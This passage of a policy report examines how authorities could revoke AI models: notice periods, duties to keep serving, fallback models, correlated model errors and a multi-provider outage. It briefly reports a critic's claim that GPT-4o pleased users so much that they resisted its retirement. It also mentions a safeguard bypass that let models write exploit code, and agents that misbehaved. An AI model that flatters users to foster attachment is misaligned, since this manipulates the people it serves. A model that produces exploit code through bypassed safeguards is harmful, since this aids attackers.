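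In October 2021 the FCC voted to revoke the authority of China Telecom Americas, a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company. The FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021) found that the Chinese government could use the company to spy on or disrupt American communications. It also found that the company had misled American agencies and broken two of the five commitments it made to them in 2007. The FCC refused to consider stricter conditions because it did not trust the company to keep them.

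The company sold mobile service over another operator's network, and many of its customers spoke Chinese. It asked for at least 18 months to let them move to other providers, arguing that few competitors offered customer service in Chinese. The FCC gave it 60 days and required it to warn customers at least 30 days before their service ended. The FCC noted that cheap alternatives existed, including some with support in Chinese, and that the company had not shown that its customers would be unable to replace the service. It also published a guide for the customers in English and Chinese.

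China Telecom Americas argued that other transitions had been much longer. Several of its examples involved telephone companies that leased parts of larger competitors' networks on regulated terms. The FCC had given them three to four years to find other facilities or negotiate commercial terms. The FCC replied that those cases did not involve ending a service to protect national security. But the leasing companies resemble dependent AI firms more closely than China Telecom's mobile customers do, because they had built their own products on another company's system. The same 60-day period might suit people who chat with an AI model but not hospitals whose software runs on it.

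In late December 2021, China Telecom announced that it would continue some services it considered outside the FCC's ruling, according to Reuters' *China Telecom plans to continue some U.S. services after FCC revokes authorization*. Rosenworcel (2021), the FCC's chairwoman, replied that the deadline was 3 January 2022 and that her staff would use every available remedy to enforce it. The FCC later revoked the authority of another Chinese company, China Unicom Americas, as Perkins Coie's *FCC Revokes Chinese Telecom’s US Authorizations* reports.

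The case shows that a regulator can give dependent customers a short deadline and refuse to extend it. The FCC's decision was easy in one respect, because customers could choose among many other mobile services. It might have been far more patient with a company that ran the only network in several states. The process also took longer than the deadline suggests, since government agencies had recommended revocation in April 2020, a year and a half before the vote.

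### What an AI rule could copy

Ofgem can find a successor within hours because any large supplier can deliver the same energy. An AI authority would have to name one in advance, as in the bank-style plan described earlier. It could still copy Ofgem's power to appoint an unwilling company, which would matter if every cloud company refused to run a model whose developer had lost its permission. If a company were forced to take over, the law would probably have to protect it from liability for faults it had not caused.

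Rules for revoking AI models could copy some details of Ofgem's process for replacing failed energy suppliers. If revocation and appointment took effect at the same moment, customers would have no gap in service. An automatic contract would spare thousands of firms from negotiating new terms that day, and the right to leave without a fee would stop the successor from trapping them. Ofgem gives candidates only a summary of the failed supplier's business and releases customers' details to the company it appoints. That restriction would matter in AI too, because the candidates would mostly be competitors who might use a customer list to win business.

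When an energy supplier fails, its successor takes on all the customers at once, so Ofgem doesn't need a queue. But Ofgem still asks the failing supplier for its register of customers who need extra help, and checks that the successor can look after people with prepayment meters, who may run out of credit. An AI authority could keep a similar register and use it as the basis for the list of critical users and the order of priority discussed earlier.

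A levy on developers could pay for these transfers. To use invented figures, if moving 500 essential users cost an average of $200,000 each, the total would be $100 million. A 0.2% levy on developers with combined revenue of $50 billion could raise that amount. Careful developers might object to paying for a careless one, although some of them would gain its customers. The authority should therefore first charge the developer that lost its permission, which, unlike most failed energy suppliers, may be able to pay.

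An administrator would be most useful when a developer was too large for anyone else to absorb. Moving a model to a new operator leaves behind some of the people who know how it works, whereas an administrator could keep them and replace only the managers. The law would need to let a court appoint an administrator for a solvent developer that was unfit to hold its permission, much as a court can for an energy supplier on public-interest grounds. The administrator would also have to decide whether to continue developing more powerful models, a question that does not arise at an electricity company. Limiting the job to running the existing models would be safer.

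This could be expensive. Bulb's administrators and their advisers had charged £52.7 million by January 2023. An AI developer that was losing money when the authority intervened might need a much larger loan than Bulb did.

### Why electricity is easier to replace than a model

Electricity is the same whoever sells it, so a household whose supplier fails can keep using its appliances. A firm that changes AI models may have to rework its product. Ofgem can choose a new supplier without asking customers because the choice affects little besides their bills. If an AI authority moved a hospital to a different model overnight, the new model could respond to every request but give dangerous answers to some of them.

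The failed energy suppliers were also only retailers, so they resemble a company that resells access to somebody else's AI model more than they resemble the model's developer. If a reseller lost its permission, another could take over its accounts and send the same requests to the same model, and the British procedure would fit quite well. It would also fit if a cloud company took over a safe model from an unfit developer. It would fit less well if the model itself were dangerous and had to be withdrawn, because customers would have to switch to a model that behaves slightly differently.

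### When a duty to serve obstructs a safety shutdown

A duty to keep serving could delay an urgent shutdown. Suppose a developer had to wait 31 days for permission to withdraw a model, and on the second day it discovered that criminals were using the model to break into hospitals' computers. The developer would have to leave the model running or break the law. An administrator could face the same conflict if the law required it to continue the service, with no exception for danger.

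Customers might also use the duty in court to delay a shutdown. Alegeus relied on a contract when it won its delay from DigiCert, and a statutory right to continued service could give an AI customer a stronger case. The law could prevent this by stating that the duty does not apply to an emergency shutdown and gives nobody a right to delay one.

The FCC dealt with a similar conflict by telling China Telecom Americas to follow the timetable in its order instead of the usual discontinuance procedure. An AI law could likewise let an authority's order override the duty to serve. The law would also need an exception for developers that discover a danger themselves, because waiting for an order could waste the most important hours. They could stop the model first and explain why to the authority within a few days.

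Some developers might abuse that exception by calling an unprofitable model dangerous to drop it without notice. The authority could fine them, but developers who feared a fine for every mistaken alarm might hesitate when the danger was real. Penalizing only bad-faith claims would reduce that risk, though bad faith is hard to prove. Even an honest emergency shutdown would cut off essential users without notice, so the exception would be much easier to accept if they already had an alternative.

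## Required notice before a model is withdrawn

A deprecation window is the minimum period between announcing a model's withdrawal and withdrawing it. It gives dependent firms time to choose another model, test it and fix whatever breaks. OpenAI advises its customers to run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch. A firm that learns of a withdrawal from an error message has to do all this while its product is down.

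### What developers promise

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it removes a generally available model from its API. The minimum is three months for image generators and for specialised variants, such as those for coding. Customers using a preview model may get only about two weeks. The company can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI said in an earlier version of the policy, *Deprecations*, that it would give "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases.

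Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before withdrawing a publicly released model. In an earlier version, Anthropic promised at least six months, subject to a footnote. Developers have a commercial reason to prefer short notice periods, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number, as Anthropic explains elsewhere.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, sets the retirement date for a generally available model at 18 months after launch. It closes the model to new customers after 12 months. It can retire a model on shorter notice if it finds a security or compliance problem.

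Google's published dates are the earliest on which it might retire a model, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Google planned to redirect requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones from 1 December 2026 instead of returning errors. This keeps customers' software running, but a firm that missed the announcement might not notice that a different model was answering.

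OpenAI and Anthropic send their notices to customers who are actively using the model. The insurer in the earlier example would hear about a withdrawal only if its software vendor passed the message on. Some vendors do, including Make, which sells tools for automating office tasks. It warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using two older Claude models would fail after that date.

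OpenAI does not always seem to follow its own policy. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would remove several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API on 14 January 2027. These appear to be generally available models, but their users got three months' notice instead of six. OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement, and one customer complained on its developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI may have shortened the notice for safety or compliance reasons, or it may classify these models differently.

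Firms that have fine-tuned one of these models have even less time. Their customised versions will stop working on the same day as the original, but OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning service will stop accepting new training jobs eight days earlier, so they may need another way to train a replacement.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) says some of them had asked for more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model. According to Nairametrics (2026), chief executive Sam Altman promised plenty of notice before any future retirement.

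On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimates at about 100,000 people. Business and education customers could keep using it for seven weeks longer than individuals, until 3 April, in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks). Software companies using the API kept some versions of GPT-4o for much longer.

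More notice would have helped people who needed to move their work to another model, but many users objected for another reason. Fortune reports that GPT-4o's remaining users found its successor less emotionally responsive, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the relationships they had formed with the old model. A longer notice period might not have helped these users, since someone attached to GPT-4o in August might be just as attached in February. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that the campaign to save the model was evidence of a problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. If he is right, a regulator could treat users' attachment as a reason to keep a model when that attachment is a harm the model caused.

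### The notice to Cursor

A withdrawal can affect a single large customer, as in the dispute over Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed a cutoff of 12 November.

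OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. During that time, Cursor would keep the existing models but would not receive new ones, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model.

OpenAI's cutoff of Cursor would probably have caused only moderate disruption. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said OpenAI served 5% of Cursor's customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. He had an interest in making the loss look small, but those customers could also have bought access directly from OpenAI and used it in Cursor.

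OpenAI never carried out the threat. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). On 2 December the companies announced an agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The companies did not disclose the financial terms (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

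OpenAI apparently obtained better terms by threatening to leave, and the notice period gave both sides time to negotiate them. An authority could likewise use a notice period to get binding commitments from a developer. However, a firm that spent October moving away from OpenAI's models did work that proved unnecessary, and it may wait longer next time.

### Whether the law requires notice

None of the AI laws and bills described earlier sets a minimum notice period for withdrawing a model. DORA requires supervisors to allow time for an exit, but only for financial firms.

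The notice periods in the EU's Data Act apply when customers want to switch cloud providers. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that these rules do not protect customers whose provider stops serving them. General contract law may entitle some customers to reasonable notice. Otherwise, a firm that depends on a model must rely on its contract, as Cursor did, or on a policy that the developer can change.

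### How long a window should be

If a model is dangerous, each extra day of notice helps dependent firms but leaves the danger in place. A simple formula shows the conflict. Let H be the harm the model does each day it stays in service, w the length of the window in days, and D(w) the disruption that remains after w days' notice. The authority should choose w to make the total loss as small as possible:

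Total loss = H·w + D(w)

Suppose the disruption from withdrawing a model shrinks by the same proportion with each day of notice, as firms move to other models. The disruption after w days of notice is then D(w) = D₀·e^(−w/τ), where D₀ is the disruption with no notice and τ is larger the more slowly firms move. If τ is 30 days, 37% of the disruption remains after 30 days of notice and 14% after 60.

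One more day of notice costs H and reduces the disruption by about D(w)/τ. The authority should extend the window until the two are equal, which gives:

Best window = τ·ln(D₀/(τH))

If H is at least D₀/τ, even the first day of notice does more harm than it prevents, and the authority should withdraw the model immediately.

The table applies the formula to the earlier invented example, in which withdrawing a model without notice would cost dependent firms $2 billion. It assumes a τ of 30 days.

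| Harm per day | Best window | Harm during the window | Disruption that remains | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 126 days | $126 million | $30 million | $156 million |
| $5 million | 78 days | $389 million | $150 million | $539 million |
| $20 million | 36 days | $722 million | $600 million | $1.3 billion |
| $50 million | 9 days | $432 million | $1.5 billion | $1.9 billion |
| $67 million or more | None | None | $2 billion | $2 billion |

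A notice period can make an authority willing to revoke a model that it would otherwise leave in use. Suppose a model does $5 million of harm a day and would stay in use for another year, doing about $1.8 billion of harm in total. Withdrawing it without notice would cost $2 billion, so the authority would not act. Withdrawing it after 78 days' notice would cost $539 million, so the authority's threat to revoke it becomes credible.

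### What the formula leaves out

Notice reduces disruption only if companies act on it. The late migrations Kim found suggest that many would not, although a year's firm notice seemed to help. If nobody prepared, a 78-day window would add $389 million of harm and leave the $2 billion of disruption unchanged. An authority could require the developer to interrupt the service briefly during the window, so that companies that missed the announcement would find out in time to prepare.

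The smooth curve also hides differences between firms. A marketing agency may need two days to switch, while a hospital that needs 60 days to test a replacement gets little benefit from 40 days' notice. The authority would need separate estimates for the groups that a withdrawal would harm most.

The formula treats the daily harm as constant. If a model harms its own users with bad advice, the harm should fall as they leave. If that harm starts at $5 million a day and users leave at the rate assumed above, the total could not exceed $150 million however long the window lasted. Misuse by criminals would not decline in the same way, and announcing the fault might attract more of them. The authority could keep the details secret, but firms would then find it harder to judge whether the developer's other models were safe to move to.

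The authority's estimate of the harm could also be badly wrong, and underestimates cost more than overestimates. Suppose it chooses 78 days because it expects $5 million of harm a day. If the true figure is $500,000, the window is too short, and the total loss is about $100 million higher than necessary. If it is $50 million, the window is too long, and the total loss is about $2.1 billion higher than necessary.

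The risk of catastrophe makes the problem much worse. If the model also carries a one-in-1,000 chance each day of a disaster costing $100 billion, the expected harm rises from $5 million to $105 million a day, and the authority should withdraw the model immediately. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $15 million a day and the best notice period is 45 days. The choice between 45 days' notice and none therefore depends on two probabilities that nobody can reliably tell apart for a new kind of danger.

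Even at the lower probability, a 45-day window would mean accepting about a one in 220 chance that the disaster happened before the model was withdrawn. The formula treats that risk as equivalent to a certain loss of $10 million a day. An authority could reasonably reject that equivalence when the disaster would kill people or be irreversible. The formula is useful for faults with moderate and roughly measurable costs, but an authority should not use it to decide how long to keep a model in service if the model might help someone make bioweapons.

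### Grading the window by severity

A law could avoid a single period for every case by setting different windows for different findings. The periods below are only illustrations.

| What the authority has found | Notice | Conditions during the window |
|---|---|---|
| A risk of mass deaths, or serious attacks already under way | None | Not applicable |
| Serious but limited harm that restrictions can reduce | One to six weeks | No new customers; dangerous features switched off |
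| A developer that breaks the rules, with a model that seems safe | Six months | No new customers |

The deadlines for revoking website certificates already vary with the type of rule broken, but DigiCert's nearly harmless fault fell under the strictest one. An AI law should therefore base notice periods on actual danger. An AI authority would also need the power to shorten a notice period if new evidence showed greater danger. Developers would argue for the least dangerous category, so the authority should be able to act before a dispute over the category is settled.

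**Emergency exceptions.** OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to give less notice when they find a safety, security or compliance problem. A legal duty to give notice would need a similar exception, but developers should have to explain why they used it. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 without stating a reason, so customers cannot tell whether it used its exception or broke its promise. The explanation could come after the shutdown, as it could under a duty to keep serving.

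**A bar on new customers** is the cap on growth suggested earlier for developers that break the rules. Microsoft already applies one in the last six months before it retires a model. OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning in stages, starting with organisations that had never used it. A bar also keeps out criminals who try to open an account after hearing about the fault, but not those who already have an account.

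**Restricted features.** If a filter halves the daily harm in the example from $5 million to $2.5 million, the best notice window grows from 78 to 98 days, and the total loss falls from $539 million to about $321 million. The saving would be smaller if the filter also blocked useful requests, as Fable 5's new classifier did, and would disappear if attackers quickly learned to get around the filter.

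**Longer periods for essential services.** OpenAI gave organisations more time with GPT-4o based on their account type, not on what they used it for. It also says that developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. A law could instead extend the notice period for hospitals and utilities that registered in advance and could show they were testing a substitute. The six-month Pentagon deadline had roughly similar exemptions. Accounts could still be stolen, so the most dangerous models should get no extension.

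### Whether notice becomes a right to delay

A required window could weaken revocation if companies came to treat it as a right. A developer ordered to withdraw a model in ten days might argue in court that it was legally entitled to 60. Its customers could make the same claim, as they could under a duty to keep serving. The developer would also keep earning money during the window. If the model brought in $10 billion a year, a 78-day window would be worth up to $2.1 billion in revenue, so a company might seek a longer window more for the revenue than for its customers' convenience.

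Deadlines also tend to slip, as they did for the Pentagon's removal of Claude, Mozilla's action against Symantec and OpenAI's cutoff for Cursor. Firms that expect an extension have less reason to prepare. But Google kept to its date for Symantec, and the FCC held China Telecom Americas to 60 days. An authority can therefore give notice and still enforce the deadline.

Requiring developers to give six months' notice before they retire a model for commercial reasons would not limit the authority, but a fixed minimum notice period for the authority itself could be very costly. If a model did $100 million of harm a day, a compulsory 60-day window would raise the total loss in the example from $2 billion to about $6.3 billion. A better rule would set a default period that the authority could shorten by giving written reasons, and would state that nobody could sue over the days cut from the notice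 period. Extensions could be limited to registered essential services, with a final date that the authority could not move.

Reliable notice could still leave firms less prepared for an emergency. A company that always gets six months to replace a model has little reason to keep a substitute ready in case the authority has to withdraw a dangerous model overnight. The authority would then face the full $2 billion of disruption in the cases where it could not wait.

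## Fallback models

A fallback model is a substitute that a firm chooses and tests in advance to take over when its main model is unavailable. It matters most when an authority has to withdraw a model without notice. In the earlier example, a tested substitute cut each firm's interruption from ten days to one. A real substitute would do this only if it could handle the firm's work, had spare computing power and did not share the withdrawn model's fault.

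### How software switches models

A firm can send its requests through a gateway, a program that connects its product to several developers' models. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, who work for a company that sells one, describe how a gateway switches:

1. It detects that the main model has failed. It may receive an error, wait too long for an answer or learn that the firm has reached its usage limit.
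2. It tries the other models on a list until one responds.
3. It translates the request into the format that model needs. Anthropic's interface, for example, takes standing instructions separately from the conversation, while OpenAI's can include them in it.

The firm's own software should then check the answer before using it, for example by confirming that it contains every field a database requires. The translation can also fail because of small details. Kim found that some replacement models rejected a setting the old model had accepted, such as a limit on answer length, so changing the model's name did not restore the service.

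A fallback model needs the conversation history as well as the latest request. Pandey and Singh simulated 750 mid-conversation failures. When the gateway forwarded only the customer's latest message, the substitute could almost never supply a fact from earlier in the conversation. When it forwarded the whole conversation, the substitute could do so 99.2% of the time. The comparison overstates the advantage of their design, because by their own account existing gateways forward the identical request, which usually already contains the whole conversation. A firm is more likely to lose the history if it relies on the developer to store it.

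Switching can also overwhelm the substitute. Pandey and Singh found that, with 100 conversations running at once, a gateway that retried failed requests at fixed intervals kept exceeding the substitute's usage limit and locked itself out. Lengthening the wait after each failure by a partly random amount solved the problem.

The gateway itself can also fail. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes faults that recur across gateway products and often produce no visible error. In one, the gateway counts the requests in progress but does not lower the count when a request fails, so it may eventually treat a healthy model as full. Failures at a model provider trigger this fault, so it can appear when the firm needs to switch.

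### Four kinds of substitute

| Substitute | Speed of switching | Quality | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same developer | Minutes, on the same account | Usually somewhat weaker; most prompts should still work | Low: an order against the developer removes both |
| Rival's model | Seconds if connected and tested, otherwise weeks | May be as good or better, but behaves differently | Moderate: it may share a cloud host or a flaw |
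| Open-weight model run in-house | Seconds if the computers are ready, months if the firm must buy them | Usually below the best hosted models, but enough for many tasks | High against outages and orders to a developer; it may still share a flaw |
| Process without AI | Hours if trained staff are available | Slower, with less capacity | Complete, as far as models are concerned |

An older model is the easiest fallback. Anthropic uses one when Fable 5's filters block a request. But developers retire older models, so a firm that relies on them has to keep replacing its fallback.

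An open-weight model run in-house gives a firm the most protection against a shutdown outside its control, but the firm pays for computers that may sit idle. Using the model every day for simple tasks could reduce this waste. After the Fable 5 suspension, a security consultant suggested in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* that companies combine the newest models with older and open-weight ones.

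A fallback process that doesn't use AI needs people to run it. *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026), an article from the South African telecommunications company Backspace Technologies, asks who answers the phone and who takes over unresolved queries when a customer-service bot fails. The article is promotional, but the question is a good one. Suppose a bot handles 9,000 of an insurer's 10,000 daily queries and staff handle the rest. Without the bot, the staff could answer about one query in ten, so the insurer would have to decide in advance which queries to answer first.

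### Measured changes in quality

The best evidence on replacing a model in a working product comes from Verint, which sells customer-service software. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how the company replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers 5.3 million queries a month. For each candidate replacement, they estimated the percentage-point change in the share of correct answers.

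| Candidate | Verint's own questions | Public test questions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | +12.8 | +8.2 | Not chosen; available in only one of four listed regions outside the US |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba, open-weight) | +9.8 | +6.4 | Chosen as the main replacement |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | +4.9 | +4.8 | Chosen for requests that include files |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google, open-weight) | +0.6 | +3.4 | Rejected; no clear improvement |
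| Nova Micro (Amazon) | −9.3 | −1.3 | Rejected |
| Two GPT-OSS models (OpenAI, open-weight) | Not measured | Not measured | Rejected; could not keep to the required format |

A switch can therefore improve or damage a product, depending on the substitute. The test sets were small, and the margins of error on these estimates are several points wide. Verint was also replacing a small, ageing model with mostly newer ones. An authority is more likely to withdraw one of the most capable models, in which case even the best available fallback may be worse.

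Verint needed two replacement models because neither did everything it needed. It had also excluded many models before testing because of concerns about privacy, bias, licences or hosting costs. A firm with strict requirements may find that it can use few of the models on the market.

The old prompt worked surprisingly well on Nova 2 Lite, and neither manual rewriting nor automatic tools clearly improved it. Tursio, by contrast, had to rewrite its prompts. Prompts seem to transfer less well the more closely they are fitted to one model. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually still helped on two other models, but by less, and in a few cases did worse than the original prompts. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that a prompt whose examples had been trimmed to suit one Qwen model failed on all five other models.

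Records of an agent's earlier work may reduce the performance lost in switching to a weaker fallback model. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a weaker model generally did better when it took over between sessions and inherited a stronger model's history than when it had run every session itself. The new model also appeared to pick up some of the old one's ways of working. If an authority had revoked the old model because its agents misbehaved, a firm would need to check that the history did not pass on the misbehaviour.

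### Testing a fallback

To have a fallback, a firm needs more than an account with a second developer. It also needs a test set of real requests with known good answers, including awkward ones. The size of the set limits what the firm can learn. If a model handles 300 typical requests without a failure, the firm can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 successes in a row.

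Someone also has to grade the answers. Verint mostly used another AI model for this and checked its grades against human judgments. On Verint's own questions, the best automatic grader accepted an estimated 38% of the answers that people had judged wrong. Casey and colleagues corrected for such errors statistically, but a firm that trusted the raw grades could badly overrate a fallback.

Testing a fallback on live requests can reveal problems that a test set misses. A firm can send copies of live requests to the fallback without showing customers the answers, then let it answer perhaps 1% of customers' requests directly. In *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026), an analyst at an advisory company recommends testing the fallback's tool use, speed, safety rules and cost as well as its answers. He also advises keeping its contract, access keys and capacity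 active.

In a scheduled drill, the firm switches off its main model and measures how long the fallback takes to start, how good its output is and whether the firm can switch back. Such drills are probably unusual, judging by public code, where only about 4.5% of the model changes in Kim's data mention a test suite.

The firm should also write down how much worse it will let its service get. A hospital might decide that its fallback will sort only head scans, that radiologists will read the others in order of arrival, and that the hospital will send new patients elsewhere if the wait exceeds four hours. Without such limits, staff would have to make those decisions during the emergency.

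A fallback that fails outright is less dangerous than one that keeps answering but loses the conversation history, misreads a form or refuses more requests than usual, because an outright failure is easy to notice. The firm can catch some of the less obvious failures by tracking refusals, unreadable outputs and customers' corrections for each model. Its software should also display an error when no model responds, to avoid the silent failures described earlier.

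### When the fallback has the same flaw

A fallback model doesn't help if an authority has to withdraw it too. When Anthropic repeated the test behind the Fable 5 suspension, all eight other models it tried could write the same exploit code. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. A rule withdrawing every model that could do this would have removed the older Claude models that customers went back to and some of the obvious alternatives. It might not have removed Kimi, because Kimi's developer generally publishes its models' weights.

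The government could also have been consistent by withdrawing none of them. On Anthropic's proposed scale for judging such bypasses, a bypass scores low if it adds little to what existing tools can do, and Anthropic says this one added nothing. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that standard. Its tests also covered only the behaviour in one report, and the government may have worried about what else a bypass could unlock in a stronger model. Even so, an authority should test the likely fallbacks before it orders a withdrawal, because if they have the same fault, the danger will remain after customers switch.

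Research on ordinary mistakes suggests that rival models are less independent than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models. In one dataset, 71 models answered four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

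Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The most accurate rival may therefore be among the most likely to repeat the main model's errors. They also found that a model used as a grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct. A firm that asks its main model to grade a weaker fallback will probably overestimate the fallback's accuracy.

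Later studies point the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
- *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Combining five programs by vote gained less than half the reliability that independent failures would have allowed.
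- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of this is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a set of models is, and that auditors should measure the models' behaviour instead. This seems right, but none of these studies shows how often rival models share a dangerous flaw. Two models can give the same wrong answer about Colombian law and still have very different safeguards against helping with a weapon.

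Switching may be easier if the fallback model makes many of the same mistakes as the old one, because staff have already learned to catch them. This gives firms some reason to choose a similar model, but an authority worried that the fallback shares the old model's dangers would prefer a different one.

### The outage of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. The times below are from Tauschek, in US Eastern time. The causes are those the companies gave, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

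| Service | Start | End | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:26 | 12:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 9:30 | Shortly after 13:00 | An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 10:43 | 12:55 | A routing error |

Nobody has established a common cause for the outages. Claude and Grok might share one, because they failed within minutes of each other and Anthropic rents computers from SpaceXAI, Grok's developer. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lease covers the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and costs $1.25 billion a month. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Engadget, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. At that point Anthropic had not said whether its problem was connected.

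OpenAI's failure began more than an hour later, and the company's explanation suggests a separate fault. Tauschek suggests that people and software switching from the failed services may have strained the others, but there is no public evidence of this. Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini. Google did not confirm a general outage, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

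On the morning of 3 September, incidents at ChatGPT and Claude overlapped for about an hour and a half, far longer than independent failures would usually produce. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives availability over 90 days as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, or about eight and 13 hours of downtime. If the two failed independently, they would be down together for an average of about three minutes in 90 days. The comparison is rough because both outages were partial, and a single overlap could be a coincidence. Still, a firm should not estimate its risk of losing both models by multiplying their individual failure rates.

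Access to several models did not fully protect the coding tool Cursor, which had problems that morning and blamed Claude and Grok, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Tauschek recommends recording the cloud, region, network and login services behind each model before counting two of them as independent. He cites a June 2025 outage in which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare lost several services because they relied on storage that failed along with Google's cloud.

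### When rivals run out of room

Even an independent fallback needs enough spare computing power. In a hypothetical market, one provider handles 40% of AI requests and two rivals handle 30% each. Each rival can handle one-fifth more than it does now, or another six percentage points of the total. If an authority shuts down the largest provider, the rivals can absorb 12 of its 40 points. The remaining 28 points, or 70% of the displaced requests, would go unserved.

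More generally, let m be the closed provider's share of traffic and s the rivals' spare capacity as a fraction of their current traffic. The rivals can absorb s(1 − m), so they can take everything only if:

s ≥ m/(1 − m)

| Share of the closed provider | Spare capacity needed to absorb it all | Displaced traffic left unserved if rivals have 20% spare |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | None |
| 20% | 25% | 20% |
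| 40% | 67% | 70% |
| 60% | 150% | 87% |

The difficulty of replacing a provider grows much faster than its market share. Rivals with enough spare capacity to serve 20% more demand than they do now could fully replace a provider only if it had no more than about 17% of the market.

Automatic switching could spread the disruption to firms that never used the closed provider. In the first example, the rivals would receive 100 points of requests but have capacity for only 72. If they served requests in no particular order, 28% of every firm's requests would fail, and retries would make the congestion worse. But the rivals would probably serve their existing customers first, leaving the displaced firms with whatever capacity remained.

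The shortage should ease with time. Rivals could postpone non-urgent work, offer smaller models or rent the closed provider's idle computers. The Colossus 1 lease shows that competitors rent computers to each other, although preparing the computers for another company's models could take weeks.

Withdrawing one model is much easier to manage than closing a provider, because the developer can run an older model on the same computers. If the older model needs no more computing power per request, customers don't have to move to a rival provider. This gives authorities another reason to withdraw only the dangerous model when the developer's other models are safe.

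### Whether the law should require a fallback

Firms may not need a legal duty if they protect themselves anyway. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, claims that most companies building AI applications keep a ready backup with another provider, but gives no figure. Abstraction layers are rare in Kim's data, which suggests otherwise, but the data cover only public code. The consultant IT Brew interviewed said that many more clients were planning properly after the Fable 5 suspension. He sells that kind of advice, but that reaction would make sense.

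A firm that prepares for ordinary outages may still be unprepared for a revocation. It can use a poor substitute or another model from the same developer for a few hours, but neither may be adequate for months. The firm also has little reason to consider how an interruption would harm other people, or how the public benefits when an authority is able to revoke a model. These gaps are widest for critical functions such as emergency care, and small for work such as writing advertisements.

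Insurance would not close the gaps in fallback arrangements. An insurer can cover many firms cheaply when their losses come at different times, but a revocation would hit all the model's users at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that regulatory action in general poses this problem. A payout would also compensate a hospital for its losses, but the hospital would still need a way to sort its scans. Insurers could help more by requiring policyholders to have a tested fallback.

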